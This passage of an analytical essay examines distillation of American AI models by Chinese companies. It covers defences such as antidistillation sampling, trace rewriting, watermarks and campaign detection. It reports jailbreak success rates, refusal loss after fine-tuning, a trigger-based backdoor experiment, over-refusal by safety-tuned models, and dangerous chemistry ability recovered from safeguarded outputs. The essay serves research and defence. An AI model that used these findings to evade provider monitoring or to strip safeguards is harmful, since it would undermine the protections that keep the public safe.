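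However, a company's willingness to pay shows only that it expected the benefit to exceed the cost, and the February campaigns may have been cheap. Stratechery's *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?* gives the price of Sol, a leading American model, as $30 per million output tokens. At that price, 150–400 billion tokens would cost $4.5–12 million. CNAS estimates that the training runs needed to measure distillation's effect would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and a developer with that budget might reasonably spend $10 million on a modest improvement. The argument from willingness to pay is stronger for Alibaba's later campaign, which would have cost $45–113 million at the same price if Lambert's assumption holds and Alibaba paid in full.

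CNAS also cites Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan University, who has said that Chinese AI companies must stop relying on shortcuts, and a former ByteDance engineer who appeared to confirm in an interview that distillation is widespread. It notes that few companies in China sell expert-written data or RL environments, and suggests that developers there may depend on American models instead.

Interconnected, a newsletter whose author visited most of China's leading AI labs in 2026, also describes the data shortage, but its author sees distillation as a quick fix and thinks a data industry is much easier to build than advanced chip-making equipment. Losing access to American models would therefore be a temporary setback. The author also expected independent companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot to rely on distillation more than labs inside large technology companies, which have their own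 data. Anthropic's later figures fit that expectation poorly, since the largest campaign it has reported was Alibaba's.

In April 2026, Epoch AI concluded that the evidence "weakly" suggested distillation reduces the computing power needed several-fold. Besides DeepSeek's distilled students, it looked for models that had been tested more broadly. Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks while training on a sixth as many tokens. Epoch AI treats that sixfold saving as an upper limit because distillation was only part of how the team made Olmo 3. It also thinks OpenAI's "mini" models are plausibly several times smaller than the models they come from, yet people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time.

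One comparison measures the reduction in training tokens and the other the reduction in parameters, and Epoch AI doesn't know exactly how either translates into computing power. OpenAI also had full access to its own larger models, so its results may overstate what an outsider can achieve from text alone. Epoch AI compares its estimate with the gap in computing spending between companies. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, so a several-fold saving would narrow the gap but not close it.

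Toner told the Senate that distillation clearly gives Chinese companies a boost but is unlikely to be the main reason they can follow American ones so quickly. She considers several other factors at least as important, including Chinese researchers' own innovations and other ways of acquiring trade secrets. Cheung also calls distillation important but not decisive. In the Reuters investigation, a US official familiar with the Chengdu talks said Washington believes industrial-scale distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, listing distillation as one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

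Lambert wrote in February that he wouldn't call distillation a crucial factor in the Chinese companies' post-training. He says it can bring large gains where a developer has no training pipeline of its own, but combining another model's outputs with an existing pipeline is a research problem. He also thinks distillation offers a way round the chip shortage, because a developer with money but too few GPUs can pay a provider to generate data. This is close to Epoch AI's view, although Lambert doesn't put a number on the saving.

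He expects distillation to matter less as developers do more RL, partly because generating rollouts takes most of the computing power in RL and the student has to generate them itself. Millidge's argument from R1-Zero, discussed earlier, supports this view. Toner and Lambert were writing before Anthropic's September report, and its much larger counts are a reason to take distillation more seriously than they did. But the counts measure effort, and Lambert's argument is about how much a given amount of effort achieves.

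Some of this disagreement comes from measuring against different baselines. Suppose a Chinese model would score 60 on a test without distillation and scores 68 with it, while the best American model scores 70. Distillation then accounts for 8 of the Chinese model's 68 points, or 12%, but closes 80% of the gap. The US official could be right about the gap and Toner right that most of the model's ability comes from elsewhere. Dean Meyer and Konstantine Buhler, whom Stratechery quotes, similarly argue that distillation may contribute only a small share of a Chinese open model's total ability and still account for a meaningful share of its advantage over American open models.

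### Has distillation moved into reinforcement learning?

Ben Thompson, who writes Stratechery, argued in July 2026 that distillation's advantage had grown over the past year because RL had become so important. He wrote that Chinese companies no longer had to build RL environments from scratch because they could use frontier models as teachers. Lambert replied that Chinese companies are not using Claude Fable or other top models as teachers during RL. He argued that graders are messy and wouldn't improve the student that much, and that nobody could afford to use such expensive models that way. He acknowledged Anthropic's reports that DeepSeek and others had used Claude in something like an RL pipeline. But the numbers of samples were very small, and he thought the companies were probably initialising an internal model or running a small experiment.

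The earlier figures on the cost of grading agentic transcripts and the reliability of open graders support Lambert's view of cost and benefit. Anthropic's September report is also consistent with his claim about Fable. Only one of its distillation cases involved Fable, and the company, Zhipu, gave up and switched to Opus 4.6 and another American company's model.

The small number of samples is a weaker argument. Anthropic doesn't say how many of DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were for grading. Even if all of them were, they would cover less than 3% of the 5.3 million attempts in R1-Zero's training. But a reward model needs far fewer judgements. R1's helpfulness reward model used 66,000 comparisons, less than half the number of exchanges. Direct grading can also have a visible effect at this scale. It did in Hong and colleagues' experiment with about 136,000 scores, although mainly when the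 student had its thinking mode off. DeepSeek's campaign could have been a minor experiment, as Lambert suspects, or the basis of a working reward model.

Thompson and Lambert are also partly talking about different things, since Thompson's claim is about avoiding the work of building RL environments and Lambert's reply is mostly about scoring rollouts. Anthropic's later disclosures support a version of Thompson's claim. Alibaba used Claude to help develop RL environments, Zhipu had it write tasks with tests, and Xiaomi had it reconstruct developers' working environments from transcripts, as part of producing data for both SFT and RL. A company can do all of this before RL begins and then score the rollouts with its own programs. None of the reported cases clearly shows a company sending its student's rollouts to a closed model while RL was running.

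### The experiment that would settle it

CNAS describes the experiment that would measure distillation's effect directly. A developer would train the same base model twice under otherwise identical conditions, once with the collected data and once without it, and compare the results.

Outsiders can't run it because they lack the Chinese company's base model, its private training data and the collected exchanges, which are scattered across several American providers. The company's published weights don't solve this, because the finished model has already been trained on whatever data its developer used. CNAS estimates that even for an outsider who had everything needed, the training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and it cites an Epoch AI projection of more than $1 billion by 2027.

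Comparing finished models doesn't show how much distillation helped. CNAS notes that Chinese models come closest to American ones on tests such as SWE-Bench Verified, which uses real software problems, and lag further behind on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI. Distillation could produce that pattern if technical skills are easier to copy, but so could developers choosing to focus limited resources on the most commercially useful skills.

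Whoever runs the experiment must also choose what the second model gets in place of the collected data. If it gets nothing, the difference in scores includes the benefit of simply having more data. A developer that lost access to Claude could train on an open model's outputs, pay experts or spend more on RL. The OpenThoughts results suggest that an open model would sometimes be the better source. A comparison with the best available replacement would probably show a smaller effect, but would give a better idea of what a company would lose if providers could stop the collection.

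CNAS recommends smaller experiments, although it warns that the results may not apply to large training runs or to new methods. For example, using an American model as a grader may have a very different effect on problems that take 10,000 tokens to solve than on problems that take 10 million. Anthropic says its research found that distillation can bring "significant uplift" in agentic work, coding and reasoning with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. It doesn't say which student models it used or how much they improved. The accused companies could run the full comparison, but publishing the result would mean admitting that they had collected the data.

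## What providers can withhold or detect at each tier

A provider can change what each response contains or look for signs of extraction across many requests. Javaheri and colleagues call these response-level and batch-level defences. Any change to a response also affects honest customers, so providers have little room to alter answers and judgements, which customers pay for. They have much more room to alter reasoning traces, which most customers can do without.

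### Making answers harder to learn from

An answer that helps a user is usually also good training text. A researcher and an attacker might both ask for the proof of a theorem, and leaving out steps would spoil it for both. Refusing works only where the provider is willing to stop answering questions on a whole subject. For example, safeguards stop Claude Fable 5 from answering cybersecurity questions, and they reportedly foiled Zhipu's attempt to copy its cybersecurity ability.

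Antidistillation sampling, which Yash Savani and colleagues introduced in 2025, changes the wording of a response so that a student learns badly from it. The provider uses a proxy, a small model that stands in for the unknown student. For each token v that the target might write next, the provider's software estimates Δ(v), the amount by which training on v would raise the proxy's loss on some task, such as mathematics. The target then draws its next token from adjusted probabilities:

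q(v) ∝ p(v) · exp(λΔ(v))

Here p(v) is the token's ordinary probability and λ sets the strength of the protection. Suppose the target gives "so" a probability of 0.7 and "then" 0.3. If λΔ is 0 for "so" and 1 for "then", the weight of "then" rises to 0.82 and its probability to 0.54. The target now picks the word that is worse for the student more often, but its text also differs more from what it would normally write, and its own accuracy falls.

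Javaheri and colleagues tested the method on a Qwen student with 0.5 billion parameters and a target with 1.5 billion. The student's scores are averages over GSM8K, Minerva Math and MATH-500:

| Strength of protection | Target's relative loss of accuracy | Student after distillation | Student after distillation and RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 38.0 | 40.6 |
| Low | 10% | 34.9 | 40.8 |
| Mild | 30% | 30.7 | 41.3 |
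| High | 86% | 13.1 | 34.3 |

The low and mild settings made no difference once the student had gone through RL, although the protection appeared to work in tests straight after distillation. Only the high setting did lasting damage to the student, and it ruined the target too. One heavily altered answer to a word problem gave the price of a soda as 45 cents instead of 90, then trailed off into unrelated instructions.

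However, even unaltered traces added only 0.3 points to what this student reached with RL alone, so the protection had almost no benefit to remove. The experiment shows that mildly altered traces do no lasting harm, but not that they are still worth stealing. A second experiment, with Llama 3.2 3B, is more informative because distillation helped more. The student scored 24.3 with RL alone and 27.9 when it first trained on unaltered traces. With low and mild protection, it scored 22.3 and 21.4, so it would have done better without the traces. Javaheri and colleagues suggest that the student may simply have had a worse teacher.

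Honest customers would get the same degraded model. In the Llama experiment, the protection had no noticeable effect on the student until the target had lost at least 10% of its accuracy, such as a drop from 60% to 54%. Javaheri and colleagues think even that loss would probably be too much for a provider to accept.

### Hiding and summarising the reasoning

Hiding the trace harms customers much less, because they still get the full answer. It also removes valuable training text. The Chinese journalist 许 reports in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* that, in a test by Anthropic, a student trained on full traces from Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, while one trained on summarised traces scored 71.8%.

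Javaheri and colleagues found a smaller difference once RL followed. They summarised the traces of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, had a small Llama model expand the summaries into full solutions, and trained Llama 3.2 3B on the results:

| Training | GSM8K | Minerva Math | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL only | 40.7 | 17.3 | 14.8 |
| Full traces, then RL | 48.7 | 23.6 | 19.4 |
| Expanded summaries, then RL | 36.7 | 22.5 | 21.0 |

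On the two harder sets, the summaries were about as useful as the full traces. On GSM8K, the student trained on summaries did worse than with RL alone. A second round of distillation and RL on harder questions closed that gap, but the student then fell about two points behind on the harder sets.

The useful information came from the summaries, since solutions that the small model wrote without them brought no gain after RL. The summaries in their original form brought no gain either. Javaheri and colleagues got similar results with the summaries that Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini return to customers. They also tried Gemini Flash 3.6, but had no full traces to compare its summaries with.

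These results and Anthropic's may both be right. Javaheri and colleagues note that earlier evaluations, including Anthropic's, measured students before any RL, which could have narrowed the difference. Their own questions were also short, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a median of only 175 reasoning tokens on each, so a summary could keep nearly everything. A summary of a trace of thousands of tokens must omit far more. The experiments used mathematics problems and students of 3 billion parameters, so they provide little evidence about long software tasks or large models.

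Researchers have also found flaws that exposed hidden traces in full. Google had fixed them by the time of these experiments, and Anthropic has since addressed them by restricting how accounts and models can reuse stored reasoning.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that the company's new methods have cut the data distillers collect by around 90 to 99 percent. The figure refers to reasoning tokens, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026). Besides the restrictions on stored reasoning, Anthropic uses classifiers to block attempts to extract it and sets tighter limits on accounts that keep trying. It has also banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of the start of an attack. Anthropic can measure only the collection it knows about, and the reported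 reduction doesn't cover answers or judgements.

### Rewriting traces and marking them

A provider that does show its model's reasoning could rewrite it first. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (Ma, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026), the target model wrote its trace as usual and a second model rewrote it. The rewrite had to keep the correct answer and make sense to a reader, but be less useful for training another model.

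To find a good instruction for the rewriter, the researchers had a language model propose candidates, then trained several proxy students on the traces rewritten under each candidate. An instruction's score was the average drop in those students' accuracy. An instruction that lowered one student's accuracy from 60% to 20% and another's from 50% to 30% would score 30 points.

The same study tested antidistillation sampling, which makes the costs easy to compare. The figures are accuracy on GSM8K in per cent:

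| Model | Original traces | Antidistillation sampling | Rewritten traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target, 7B | 88.8 | 63.6 | 91.7 |
| Student, Llama 3.2 1B | 30.1 | 7.9 | 5.9 |
| Student, Llama 3.2 3B | 57.7 | 19.6 | 8.6 |
| Student, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 74.9 | 30.5 | 13.6 |

On the harder MATH benchmark, antidistillation sampling lowered the target's score by 5.4 points, while rewriting raised it by 22.3. The improvement is misleading because the rewriter was gpt-oss-120b, a much larger model that corrected some of the target's mistakes. A company protecting its strongest model would have no stronger model to rewrite its traces, and would have to pay to run a second model on every trace.

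Paraphrasing the rewritten traces before training made the students even worse. But Ma and colleagues tested only supervised fine-tuning, a limitation that Javaheri and colleagues criticise in earlier work. RL might help. Qwen2.5 1.5B scored 49.9% on GSM8K before any further training in Javaheri and colleagues' evaluation, but only 13.6% in Ma and colleagues' evaluation after training on rewritten traces. The evaluations differ, but the gap suggests that the traces disrupted an ability the student already had, which RL may be able to restore.

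A provider can also embed a watermark when it rewrites traces. Ma and colleagues had the rewriter add a phrase linking a secret trigger to a chosen target phrase in 10% of the traces. A student trained on them learns the link, so the provider can test a suspect model with prompts that contain the trigger. With 20 prompts, the test identified all three students in 99–100% of trials and wrongly flagged a model not trained on the traces in at most 2%. With five prompts, it identified two of the students almost every time, but Llama 3.2 3B only 55% of the time. The watermark changed the students' accuracy by about one percentage point.

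Older methods did much worse. One that makes certain tokens more likely lowered the target's accuracy to 71% and left no detectable mark on either Llama student. Another, based on synonyms, flagged nearly every untrained model. Three attempts to remove the new watermark failed, and each lowered the students' accuracy by at least 22 points.

A watermark can provide evidence of extraction afterwards if the provider can query the suspect model, but it can't prevent the extraction. The low false-alarm rate comes from repeated trials on a few models, so a provider would want to test many more unrelated models before accusing a company.

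### Why a grade is hard to protect

When a model grades a response, the provider can withhold almost nothing except the explanation. Customers checking a product often need the explanation to learn why a response failed, and an attacker running RL may need only the numerical grade. A grade from one to ten also has little room for a watermark.

Giving wrong grades on purpose would probably hurt honest customers more than attackers. An RL run averages out most random errors, while a business choosing between two versions of its chatbot may have only a few hundred grades to average over. A consistent bias would damage the student model more than random errors would, but it would also mislead the business.

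Providers have to rely mainly on detection to stop attackers from collecting judgements, because refusing to grade would take away a common use of these models. The Frontier Model Forum notes that developers increasingly automate evaluation by having language models grade other models' outputs. A company testing its customer-service bot may send the same rubric with thousands of different responses, much as an attacker would.

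### Detecting a campaign across many requests

Anthropic gives an example of a prompt that looks ordinary on its own. It asks the model to act as an expert data analyst and base its insights on real data and transparent reasoning. The prompt becomes suspicious when variations arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. Anthropic looks for heavy use concentrated in a few areas, highly repetitive prompts, and content that would be especially valuable for training. Providers can also find signs of coordination outside the prompts. DeepSeek's accounts, for example, shared payment methods and sent requests at coordinated times.

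Request volume alone is a weak signal of extraction. *Inference-Layer Security* (2026) simulates an account collecting training data alongside a legitimate heavy user. The collecting account sends about 33 requests per session and the legitimate user about 25, which is too close to tell them apart. The collecting account can be distinguished by its more regular timing and phrasing, but many legitimate businesses also run automated jobs with fixed templates.

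Other detectors compare whole batches of traffic. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) describes one that converts each query into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then checks whether a recent batch differs from past ordinary traffic. The batch can come from one account, a group of accounts or the whole service, and nobody has to label individual queries as attacks.

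Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, tested how well a provider could detect extraction from queries alone by adding simulated campaigns to a public log of ChatGPT conversations. Each campaign used 50 accounts, none busier than a typical user. On 17 weeks of held-out data, detectors that looked for related groups of accounts caught simple campaigns in 86–100% of weeks, with false alarms in about 2%. In earlier tests, monitors that examined one account at a time caught almost none.

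Ordinary users also behave alike, which limits any such detector. A homework deadline can send hundreds of students to the same problems, and a company may run one script from several accounts. A campaign has to stand out more than the most unusual of these groups. Suppose a detector may raise false alarms in at most a share α of weeks, and a legitimate group behaves exactly like the campaign in a share π of weeks. Khilar shows that the detector can then catch the campaign in at most α/π of weeks. If α is 1% and π is 10%, that is at most one week in ten. The limit matters especially for grading, because legitimate evaluation can look exactly like a campaign to collect a model's judgements.

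The campaigns were also unusually easy to find, because the 50 accounts made up 14–50% of those monitored. Khilar found no usable detector when their share was 2.5% or less, and 50 accounts among 100,000 would be 0.05%. If a campaign relays real users' requests, as Anthropic says Moonshot's and DeepSeek's did, its queries may be impossible to distinguish from ordinary traffic.

Detection works better when the provider has other evidence. Once a provider had used payment or network records to identify 30% of a campaign's accounts, it could find 96–100% of the total by comparing their queries, although Khilar set the thresholds for this test with information a provider wouldn't have. Campaigns that escaped every detector improved the student at most 42% as much as an easily detected one did, but Khilar tested this with only one very small student and one benchmark.

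### What false alarms cost

Khilar's detectors couldn't distinguish extraction from evaluation. In the earlier tests, the main detector raised an alarm in about 80% of weeks when three or ten accounts worked through the GSM8K test questions, as researchers might to measure a model. It raised alarms about as often for distillation. Khilar therefore recommends that a person review each alarm before the provider acts on it.

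A mistaken accusation of distillation can have serious consequences for a business that depends on a model. KIberblick's *Destillationsvorwurf gegen einen API-Kunden* (2026) describes a post on the forum Hacker News by someone who said Anthropic had accused their company of distillation and given it 24 hours to prove otherwise. The poster wrote that the company trained no models, and suspected that the accusation was triggered by automated benchmarks the company ran whenever it changed its AI settings. The poster is anonymous and published no evidence, so the case shows only how such a mistake could happen.

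Even a very accurate classifier produces many false alarms when attacks are rare. Anthropic puts the false-positive rate of its classifier for reasoning extraction below 0.1%. If one request in 10,000 were an attack, a million requests would contain 100 attacks, and a 0.1% false-positive rate would block about 1,000 legitimate requests. Anthropic has charged for blocked requests since 24 September 2026, so customers pay for some of these mistakes. According to 许, some developers had to update their software for the new restrictions, and Anthropic gave up meaningful revenue by turning away distillers' traffic.

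### Sharing evidence between companies

An attacker can spread requests across several providers, so each may see only part of a campaign. CNAS divides the available evidence into four kinds: the prompts, the customer's identity, the network the request came from, and behaviour over time. OpenAI can see all four when a customer uses its API directly, but may see little when the customer reaches the same model through Microsoft's or Amazon's cloud. Routing services hide more, because the request can arrive under the service's name and network address.

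Anthropic said in February 2026 that it was sharing technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities. But privacy promises limit how much companies can share. Amazon, for instance, guarantees customers of its model-hosting service that it won't share their prompts or the models' responses with the models' developers. Many businesses choose a cloud service partly for that protection, so weakening it to catch attackers would take away something they value.

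The US Stored Communications Act restricts when a provider may disclose customers' messages and records. It allows some disclosure to protect the provider's own rights or property, but CNAS considers it unclear how the Act applies to industry-wide sharing. Competitors that exchange information may also worry about antitrust law. CNAS wants the government to issue guidance that companies may share account indicators, network origins and behavioural patterns, but not legitimate users' personal information.

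CNAS also proposes that companies share hashes of suspicious prompts, perhaps through the Frontier Model Forum. A hash is a short code calculated from a text. If their hashes matched, two providers could tell that they had received the same prompt without showing each other the text. An ordinary hash matches only identical text. CNAS also wants to match similar prompts, which requires codes that preserve some information about the content and therefore protect privacy less well.

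### Which tier is hardest to protect

Reasoning is the easiest to protect, because a provider can withhold most of it and still sell a useful product. It is also the only tier for which Anthropic has reported a large reduction. Answers are harder to protect because the provider has to deliver them in full. But an attacker usually needs a lot of them, which gives detectors more evidence, and the provider can watermark their text.

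Judgements are probably the hardest to protect. Grading every rollout in an RL run takes enough calls to attract attention, but collecting grades to train a reward model takes far fewer. A rule against suspicious grading requests would also miss methods that infer judgements from the target model's ordinary answers. It would achieve little where an open model can grade almost as well.

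## Whether safety training survives extraction

Anthropic opposes unauthorised distillation partly on safety grounds. When it reported the first campaigns, it wrote that models built this way are "unlikely to retain" the safeguards that stop people from using Claude to develop bioweapons or carry out cyberattacks. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026) makes the weaker claim that guardrails "do not necessarily transfer".

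A hosted model usually has two layers of safeguards. Safety training makes the model refuse some requests, and separate classifiers on the provider's servers block harmful requests or outputs. The attacker never receives the classifiers, so extraction does not copy that layer. Whether the refusals survive depends on what the attacker collects and how the student model is trained afterwards.

### Answers, with or without refusals

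A student can learn to imitate refusals, since they are ordinary text. But someone collecting programming work has little reason to send harmful requests, and a filter for unhelpful responses would remove most of the refusals that do appear, so the student would get few or no examples of when to refuse.

Copying refusals on purpose doesn't always work either. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) describes an attempt to protect three small models against jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round safety training) by fine-tuning them on another model's safe responses. This made them easier to jailbreak. When the data contained only simple refusals, the jailbreak success rate fell by 1.7% for Qwen3-8B and 6.7% for Llama 3 8B, but rose by 7.0% for Gemma 2 2B. All three models also became worse at grade-school mathematics.

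A student model that already refuses harmful requests mostly keeps refusing them after training on harmless answers from a model that also refuses. In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 2 and Qwen2.5 students on harmless text from chat models of the same family. When the source models' refusals were intact, the students complied with 2% and 6% of 100 harmful requests, compared with 1% and 4% for the sources. The researchers then weakened the source models' refusals until those models complied with 97% and 92% of the requests. Students trained on harmless text from the weakened models complied with 33% and 60%.

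A student that has never learned to refuse is unlikely to pick it up from harmless text. The closest evidence comes from an artificial case in which Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, trained models to refuse whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt. The models refused 99–100% of triggered prompts, but students trained on their ordinary text refused at most 3%. Students trained on the full token probabilities for the same kind of text refused 19–85.5%, but providers don't return those probabilities. Real safety refusals also appear only on certain prompts, so they may be lost in the same way.

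More general tendencies can pass through ordinary answers. Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, trained two versions of Qwen3-32B, one of them more willing to accept a risk of human harm to get a job done. Both versions wrote worked answers to science questions, and students with different base models trained only on the correct ones. In a test that made them choose between their objective and someone's safety, the students avoided harm this often:

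| Student | Cautious source | Original source | Harm-accepting source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 59% | 46% | 31% |
| Granite 4.1 8B | 52% | 45% | 28% |

The source made no consistent difference to how often students complied with harmful requests. The effect was weaker when Tang and Yen repeated the experiment with a Mistral model as the source. A target's caution can therefore influence a student that doesn't inherit its refusals.

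### Reasoning traces

The best-known students trained on traces are less safe than the models they started from. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (Li, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 open models and consistently found this decline in DeepSeek's R1 students. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that one of these students, the 8-billion-parameter Llama, complied with 44% of harmful requests. After further fine-tuning on 15 harmless datasets or settings, a simple classifier reading the student's internal activations could separate harmful requests from harmless ones as well as before. Such a model seems to keep the information it needs to refuse, even when it complies.

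The size of the loss depends on the test. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning models of up to 14 billion parameters with matching ordinary chat models. On a set of adversarial harmful prompts, the safety score fell from 80% for the chat models to 20% for the distilled ones. But the distilled models were only slightly more toxic, and they revealed private data less often than the chat models (50% of the time, compared with 97%) when example exchanges encouraged them to. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) tested six model pairs in Chinese and also found mixed results. The distilled models generally refused less, but four of the six gave harmful answers less often than before distillation.

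An attacker could also collect traces in which the target reasons about whether to help with a harmful request. Students trained on such traces only partly learn to do this. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026), researchers sampled eight responses to each harmful query. For many of the queries that a student had first answered unsafely, more than half of its responses were safe.

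The traces themselves may be part of the problem. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) identifies five risky patterns in traces collected to teach safe behaviour. In one, the model concludes in its trace that it should refuse, but helps anyway in its answer. Removing every example with a risky pattern would have left only 6.6% of the data.

### Judgements

A student model trained on a grader's scores learns only the standards the grader applies. If the rubric for a program covers only whether the code works, a refusal scores zero, so any harmful request in the training set teaches the student to comply.

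Safety can also decline when the training tasks are harmless. Kini and colleagues tested models trained with RL on rewards for good reasoning. With neutral instructions, their average toxicity score was 31%, compared with 18% for the matching chat models, and they gave stereotyped responses 14% of the time, compared with 5% for the chat models. Those rewards didn't have to come from a closed model's grades, so the decline is an effect of narrow rewards in general.

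An attacker could include safety in the rubric, as Anthropic does when its own models compare responses against written principles. The target's caution can also affect its judgements without that instruction. Tang and Yen trained students on the students' own attempts, scored with token probabilities from the two Qwen3 versions. Students scored by the harm-accepting version avoided harm less often than those scored by the other version (28% against 36% for Qwen2.5, and 33% against 43% for Granite). An outsider rarely gets such detailed scores. A mark out of ten can carry much less information about a model's disposition, but Tang and Yen didn't test such marks.

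### Tests of leading Chinese models

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated three DeepSeek models in September 2025. With a common jailbreak, the most secure of them responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. In tests by the research organisation FAR.AI, attackers with little skill got past the safeguards of a newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, in 98–100% of attempts (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026, *Security Stress Test*).

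Results for other developers vary more. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model refused most malicious cybersecurity requests, even with a jailbreak. But it refused none of ten agentic tasks that required building working exploits for software flaws. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones. The UK's AI Security Institute and CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 in their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The model's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting exploit development or offensive operations, and it completed a simulated attack on a small corporate network in one of ten attempts.

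These comparisons don't isolate the effect of safety training. CAISI ran the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on CAISI's own servers, but tested the hosted American models with their public safeguards on, including any classifiers. Such filters can make a large difference, as DeepSeek found when it tested R1 with and without one. The evaluations also don't include a version of each Chinese model trained without American models' outputs, so they can't show how much extraction contributed to the results.

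### Extraction, developers' choices and open weights

Extraction can weaken safeguards by itself, because fine-tuning on harmless data often erodes refusals. König and colleagues' results suggest that the effect is small when the target has strong safeguards and the student comes from the same family. The larger losses in R1's students may have come from R1's own weak safeguards, the long traces used in training, DeepSeek's omission of further safety training with RL, or some combination of these. A lack of permission can't explain the losses, because DeepSeek was distilling its own model.

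A student's safety depends heavily on how the developer trains it after extraction. Tang and Yen gave their students preference training, which teaches a model to favour the safer of two responses. On one benchmark, compliance with harmful requests fell from 21% to 7% for the original source's Qwen2.5 student and from 9% to below 1% for its Granite student, without a significant loss on science questions. Supervised fine-tuning on the same safety prompts instead raised compliance to at least 60%. Even after preference training, students of the harm-accepting source remained less cautious than students of the original.

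Added safeguards can also make a model refuse too much. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) compares DeepSeek's 7B Qwen student with two safety-tuned versions. The original responded safely to 72% of the harmful requests that appeared whole in a long text, and both tuned versions responded safely to all of them. The tuned versions were less reliable when they had to piece the request together. They also refused 36% and 41% of harmless test prompts, compared with 1.6% for the original.

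Li and colleagues' ranking is further evidence that developers' choices matter. Of the 32 open models they ranked, the three safest were OpenAI's two gpt-oss models and Alibaba's Qwen3-Next. The researchers suggest that the differences between families may reflect how much each company invests in safety. Qwen3-Next shows that a Chinese developer can release an open model with comparatively strong safeguards. But it came out in September 2025, before the Claude campaign that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba, so it isn't evidence that a model trained on data from that campaign would be equally safe.

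Publishing a model's weights creates a separate problem, because anyone who has them can retrain the model to stop refusing. CAISI notes that this holds however robust the safeguards are. It applies to gpt-oss as much as to GLM-5.2. Even a model distilled from Claude with every refusal intact would lose that protection once someone retrained its published weights this way. But a developer that keeps a distilled model on its own servers can add its own classifiers.

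### Harmful ability from harmless outputs

Even if a target refuses every harmful request, its harmless answers may make another model more dangerous. Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, tested this with four open models whose refusals other people had already removed. They fine-tuned each on harmless responses from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and measured its performance on dangerous chemistry tasks. The result is the share of the gap to an unrestricted Claude that the training closed:

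share recovered = (student after − student before) / (target − student before)

If the student scored 2 before training and 2.8 after, and the target scored 4, the share of the gap closed would be 40%. The actual shares ranged from 25% for the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, to 39% for Llama 3.3 70B. Training on textbooks or on the open models' own responses helped little or made the models worse, so Claude's outputs contributed something those sources didn't.

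Safeguards reduced the gain but did not prevent it. In a separate comparison, Llama 3.3 70B recovered 51% of the gap using harmful outputs and 34% using harmless ones. A stronger target model can more than offset that reduction, as harmless responses from the newer Claude Opus 4 closed 71% of the original gap.

A language model scored the answers, and its preferences matched human experts' preferences 88% of the time. But in a separate test it caught only about half of the errors that had been deliberately inserted, and a single error can make a procedure useless. The percentages therefore measure the quality of the written answers better than they measure anyone's chance of carrying out the procedures successfully. The study also covers only eight tasks in one field.

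Kaunismaa and colleagues' finding makes extraction a safety concern even when a student model's refusals are strong, because someone may later remove those refusals. The concern also applies to customers with full permission to distil, who would receive the same harmless text, so it isn't specific to Chinese companies or to breaches of contract.

### Benefits, and who makes the security case

Permitted distillation gives people models that are cheaper to run, and some of those models are comparatively safe. Mansurov and colleagues name Google's Gemma 3 among the families whose developers used distillation, and Li and colleagues rank it among the three safest open families. Researchers also depend on distilled models. Several of the safety studies above used DeepSeek's R1 students, which anyone can download and examine.

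The US and Chinese governments agree that distillation has proper uses. In their September 2026 advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI call it "legitimate and useful" in research but accuse six companies of abusing it. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) quotes China's commerce ministry describing distillation as a neutral method that American companies use too. The ministry accuses Washington of a double standard and of trying to suppress competition.

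The companies that warn about national security also have money at stake. CNAS observes that American developers' business strategies depend on having better models than their competitors, and that they lose more by helping a rival than they gain from the extra sales. The export controls that Anthropic supports would also hold back its Chinese rivals. Just Security, which favours sanctions, addresses the charge that American companies are hypocritical because they trained their own models on material scraped from the internet.

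Government evaluators aren't entirely detached either. The US Commerce Secretary, whose department includes CAISI, presented CAISI's DeepSeek results as proof that "American AI dominates". But DeepSeek and Z.ai publish their models' weights, so other researchers can test the safeguards themselves.
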